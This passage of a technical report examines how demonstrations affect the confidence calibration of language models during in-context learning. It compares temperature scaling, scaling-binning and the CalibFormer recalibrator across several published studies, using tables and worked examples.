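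Zhang and colleagues tried temperature scaling on the base model LLaMA-2-7B. They fitted the temperature in three ways: once with no demonstrations, separately for each shot count, and separately for each prompt. The table shows averages over one, two, three, four and eight demonstrations, recalculated from the paper's individual entries because some of its printed averages don't match them. For example, the paper gives an average of 0.139 for SST-2 with a temperature per shot count, but the six entries average 0.082.

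| Task | Uncorrected ECE | Zero-shot temperature | Temperature per shot count | Temperature per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.085 |
| CB | 0.225 | 0.209 | 0.232 | 0.188 |
| RTE | 0.124 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.084 |
| AGNews | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.079 | 0.080 |

Fitting a separate temperature for each shot count barely helped. With one demonstration on SST-2, it reduced ECE from 0.223 to 0.197. This counts against the idea that demonstrations harm this model's calibration only by scaling all its logits by the same factor. Applying the zero-shot temperature to prompts with demonstrations also worsened calibration on AGNews at every shot count.

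Differences between prompts explain some of the failure. Accuracy on SST-2 with one demonstration had a standard deviation of 0.140 across runs. With 300 questions, it would have been about 0.025 if each question had received fresh demonstrations, as the paper describes. So the questions in a run must have shared a prompt, and some prompts were much better than others. A single temperature can't suit both a prompt that gives 60% accuracy and one that gives 90% unless the model's confidence already reflects the difference. Fitting a temperature to each prompt helped most on RTE, where it removed about a third of the calibration error.

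Much of the remaining calibration error on CB may be noise, because the test set is so small. LLaMA-2-7B was right on about half of the questions once it had demonstrations, and even a perfectly calibrated model with that accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.17 on a test set of this size. ECE on CB improved greatly only with no demonstrations, falling from 0.125 to 0.015. Accuracy there was 0.339, no better than guessing among three labels, so a high temperature could calibrate the model by pushing every confidence towards one third.

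It is also unclear whether the paper applied the temperature to logits. The published pseudocode divides the model's "original output" by the temperature and applies a softmax, but the paper elsewhere defines this output as a probability. If the code used probabilities instead of logits, the experiments tested a weaker correction. Label probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 differ by 0.80, and those of 0.99 and 0.01 differ by 0.98, so the two predictions would have similar confidences after correction. The corresponding differences in logits are 2.2 and 4.6.

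### Errors that a temperature cannot remove

Label bias adds to a logit, and a temperature can only multiply. The table applies the best temperature to the earlier two-label model, with an accuracy of 80% and a bias that adds 1 to the logit of "Positive":

| | Accuracy | Confidence with the bias | After the best temperature (1.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Positive" | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Answers "Negative" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
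| ECE | | 0.160 | 0.136 |

The temperature reduces the overconfidence on "Positive" but worsens the underconfidence on "Negative". Subtracting 1 from the logit of "Positive" would bring ECE to zero. LLaMA-2-7B's results on SST-2 would look like this if label bias caused most of its error with one demonstration. They don't prove that it did, because a temperature would be just as ineffective against any error that combines overconfidence and underconfidence.

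### Scaling-binning

Zhang and colleagues had more success with scaling-binning, a method from Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. It divides the validation set into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a smooth function that turns the model's confidence into a corrected one.
2. On the second part, choose bins so that each holds the same number of corrected values.
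3. On the third part, average the corrected values in each bin. From then on, every answer that falls in a bin gets that bin's average as its confidence.

Histogram binning, an older method, sets each bin's value to the share of its answers that were right. If two of a bin's three answers are right, that share is 0.67, and one more mistake would halve it. The corrected values of the same three answers might be 0.71, 0.74 and 0.80. Because these values are close together, their average is much steadier, and the method that uses it needs fewer labelled examples.

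The last step also makes the remaining error measurable. Ordinary scaling lets errors cancel inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins on an image classifier after ordinary scaling, but when they used more bins, they found that the true error was at least twice that. Scaling-binning gives all the answers in a bin the same confidence, so errors can't cancel this way.

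When scaling-binning was fitted separately at each shot count, average ECE over one to eight demonstrations was 0.008 on SST-2, 0.010 on AGNews, 0.094 on CB and 0.096 on RTE. These averages fit Zhang and colleagues' statement that the method brings the error below 0.1, but on RTE the error rose steadily with the number of demonstrations and passed 0.11 at eight. Fitting a separate temperature for each prompt did better on RTE.

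The lowest ECE figures are hard to believe if they measure error in the confidence of the top answer. Scaling-binning reached 0.007 on SST-2 with one demonstration, and 0.004 when fitted per prompt, but a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy on 300 test items would have an ECE of about 0.02 even if all its answers shared one bin.

The correction fitted with no demonstrations gave an even stranger result. On AGNews, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy was 0.573 without demonstrations and 0.868 with eight. This zero-shot correction still gave an ECE of 0.014 at eight demonstrations, so mean confidence must have been at least 0.854. A correction fitted to answers that were right 57% of the time would be unlikely to produce confidences that high.

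A possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues computed the corrected error over every label, not just the top one. Kumar and colleagues define such a measure, the marginal calibration error. A model that gave each of the four news topics a probability of 0.25 on every article would have a marginal error of zero on a balanced test, even though its probabilities wouldn't distinguish one topic from another. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy or AUROC after the correction, so it's unclear whether the corrected confidences still distinguish good answers from bad ones. Until someone reports those figures, I wouldn't treat the SST-2 result as evidence that the problem is solved.

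### Demonstrations as a validation set

Fitting a correction for each prompt usually takes extra labelled examples. Dhar and colleagues noticed that the prompt already contains some. A language model reads from left to right, so it assigns probabilities to each demonstration's label before seeing it. A prompt with k demonstrations therefore supplies k predictions with known answers.

Here are invented probabilities for the four-shot film-review prompt from the start of the report.

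| Position | Review | True label | Model's answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The jokes fall flat. | Negative | Negative, 0.60 |
| 2 | I would happily see it again. | Positive | Negative, 0.90 |
| 3 | Two hours I will never get back. | Negative | Negative, 0.80 |
| 4 | The cast is superb. | Positive | Positive, 0.95 |
| 5 | A slow start, but the ending is lovely. | Unknown | Positive, 0.95 |

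The model was right on three of the four demonstrations, and its one mistake had a confidence of 0.90. The simplest way to use these results is to fit a temperature to the four predictions. The best-fitting temperature is about 2.9, which lowers the confidence on the fifth review from 0.95 to 0.74.

Four examples are very few for choosing a temperature, so Dhar and colleagues trained a small separate network, CalibFormer, to judge the whole sequence. At each position it receives five numbers:

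- the model's highest label probability
- its second-highest label probability
- whether its previous answer was right (1 or 0)
- the probability it gave to the previous true label
- the squared shortfall of that probability from 1

The five values at position 3 in the example are 0.80, 0.20, 0, 0.10 and 0.81. CalibFormer is a transformer with 0.61 million parameters, and its output at the last position estimates the chance that the language model's answer is right. If a user wants probabilities for all the labels, a search finds the temperature that gives the top label this confidence.

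The training data came from three language models on ten classification tasks, in prompts with 20 demonstrations. Dhar and colleagues ignored CalibFormer's errors at the first five positions so that it would learn to rely on the record of right and wrong answers rather than on general expectations about tasks. They also altered some of the training data, flattening the models' probabilities or replacing the true labels with sampled ones, to include models better or worse calibrated than the original three. The five numbers don't depend on the subject of the task, so Dhar and colleagues could apply CalibFormer to new tasks and models without retraining it.

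### Results on new models and tasks

The table gives averages with randomly chosen demonstrations. None of these four models or their test tasks appeared in CalibFormer's training. The temperature is fitted to the demonstrations in each prompt, and the Brier score runs from 0 to 2.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, CalibFormer | Brier, uncorrected | Brier, temperature | Brier, CalibFormer |
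|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.646 | 0.575 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.406 | 0.372 | 0.356 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.308 | 0.321 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.223 |

For Phi-4-mini and Gemma, the temperature alone removed nearly two thirds of the error. For Qwen and Gemini, it lowered ECE but raised the Brier score, so the individual probabilities got worse even though average calibration improved. A temperature fitted to a few demonstrations is noisy, and this noise makes the correction vary between prompts. CalibFormer improved both measures on all four models.

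Two other methods worked less well for Phi-4-mini. Averaging the model's probabilities over five orderings of the demonstrations lowered ECE only to 0.214. The label-bias correction from Jang and colleagues raised ECE to 0.278 and also reduced accuracy.

### Why temperature scaling seems to fail in one paper and work in the other

Zhang and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling can't fix miscalibration in in-context learning, while Dhar and colleagues call it a strong baseline. The errors that remain after scaling are much closer than you would expect from these conclusions. With a separate temperature for each prompt, LLaMA-2-7B had an ECE of 0.080 to 0.085 on three of its four tasks. The four newer models had an ECE of 0.073 to 0.091.

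The results differ mainly in the calibration error before temperature scaling. LLaMA-2-7B started at 0.09 to 0.12 on those three tasks, which left little error to remove. Phi-4-mini started at 0.257. It is also instruction-tuned and overconfident on most tasks, and a temperature above 1 can reduce overconfidence. The remaining errors may be similar partly by chance, because one paper uses binned ECE and the other smooth ECE, and the tasks are different.

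Sharp distributions therefore seem to cause a large part of the error in some recent models. Demonstrations may not have caused the sharpness, since tuning can make a model overconfident without them. If demonstrations did cause it, the best temperature would rise with the shot count. Neither paper publishes its fitted temperatures.

### More demonstrations, better corrections

Dhar and colleagues report that every recalibration method they plotted for Phi-4-mini worked better as the prompt grew, while the uncorrected error fell only slightly. Longer prompts contain more predictions to check, so a correction can improve even if the model's own confidence becomes no better calibrated.

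Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a task, and a calibrator uses only the number r of the k demonstrations that the model answered correctly. A standard estimate of the model's accuracy is (r + 1)/(k + 2), which is one half with no demonstrations and moves towards the observed share as k grows. Its average ECE is 0.16 with three demonstrations and 0.06 with fifteen. The estimate doesn't use the language model's probabilities, so the improvement comes only from having more demonstrations.

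The published averages over three models show the same trend, but the contrast is modest. CalibFormer's ECE fell 9%, from 0.060 with 3 to 10 demonstrations to 0.054 with 5 to 15, while the uncorrected error fell 5% over the same two ranges, which overlap.

A simple record of successes and failures seems to contain most of the useful information. CalibFormer's ECE was 0.055 instead of 0.054 when its only inputs were the model's confidence and whether the model was right. Logistic regression on averages of the inputs, which ignores their order, reached 0.057. Adding an embedding of each text raised ECE to 0.085 because the network memorised its training tasks.

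### Information the model does not fully use

CalibFormer's inputs all come from the prompt and the model's own predictions. If these inputs can be used to halve the calibration error, the model's confidence on the question doesn't fully reflect the information in them. An ideal Bayesian predictor would already have become less confident after making several confident mistakes on the demonstrations.

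CalibFormer might get some of the gain just by lowering every confidence, having learned in training that language models are usually overconfident. A direct test would remove the demonstrations and keep only the probabilities for the question, but none of the published ablations does this.

Phi-4-mini's results on two tasks suggest that the demonstrations matter. With random demonstrations, its accuracy was 0.264 on WildGuard and 0.525 on MedQA, and its calibration errors before correction were 0.465 and 0.218. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was almost the same on both tasks, at 0.73 and 0.74. After correction, its mean confidence was at most 0.36 on WildGuard and at least 0.46 on MedQA. A rule that lowered all confidences equally would have left the two means close together.

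Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) provide related evidence in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*. They scored a prompt mainly by the probability the model gave to the labels of its demonstrations, then adjusted the prompt's numerical representation to raise this score. Across 12 tasks built from meaningless strings, mean accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.71 for Llama 3.1-8B and from 0.65 to 0.72 for Qwen3-4B. The model's predictions on its demonstrations therefore give some indication of how well it has grasped the task.

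Scores that reward confidence can also mislead. On a task that asked whether a list contained duplicates, the score for Qwen3-4B rose a lot while accuracy rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. Saglam and Kalogerias found that the model had become more certain of "True" or "False" without getting better at choosing between them. They did not measure calibration error, but a method that rewards confidence could create overconfidence in this way. CalibFormer avoids the problem by leaving the language model unchanged and learning from whether its answers were right.

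### Limits of the corrections

CalibFormer works only for classification, not for tasks like writing essays or summaries, because it needs a list of allowed labels and earlier answers that are each clearly right or wrong.

The method also needs the model's probabilities on the demonstrations. An open model can provide these in the same pass that answers the question, provided the labels differ in their first token. Many commercial services return probabilities only for the text they generate, so each demonstration needs its own request, and a 15-shot prompt takes 16 requests instead of one. The service for Gemini 2.5 Flash returned at most 20 token probabilities at a time. Dhar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, none with more than five labels.

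A correction can make calibration worse when the model is already well calibrated. On Amazon Counterfactual, with demonstrations similar to the question, Qwen 3.5-9B had an ECE of 0.043. CalibFormer raised it to 0.063, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.073. Dhar and colleagues say such differences are generally within the standard error, but still recommend CalibFormer as the default because users rarely know in advance whether a model is calibrated on their task. A user with a few hundred labelled examples could check by measuring the error with and without the correction.
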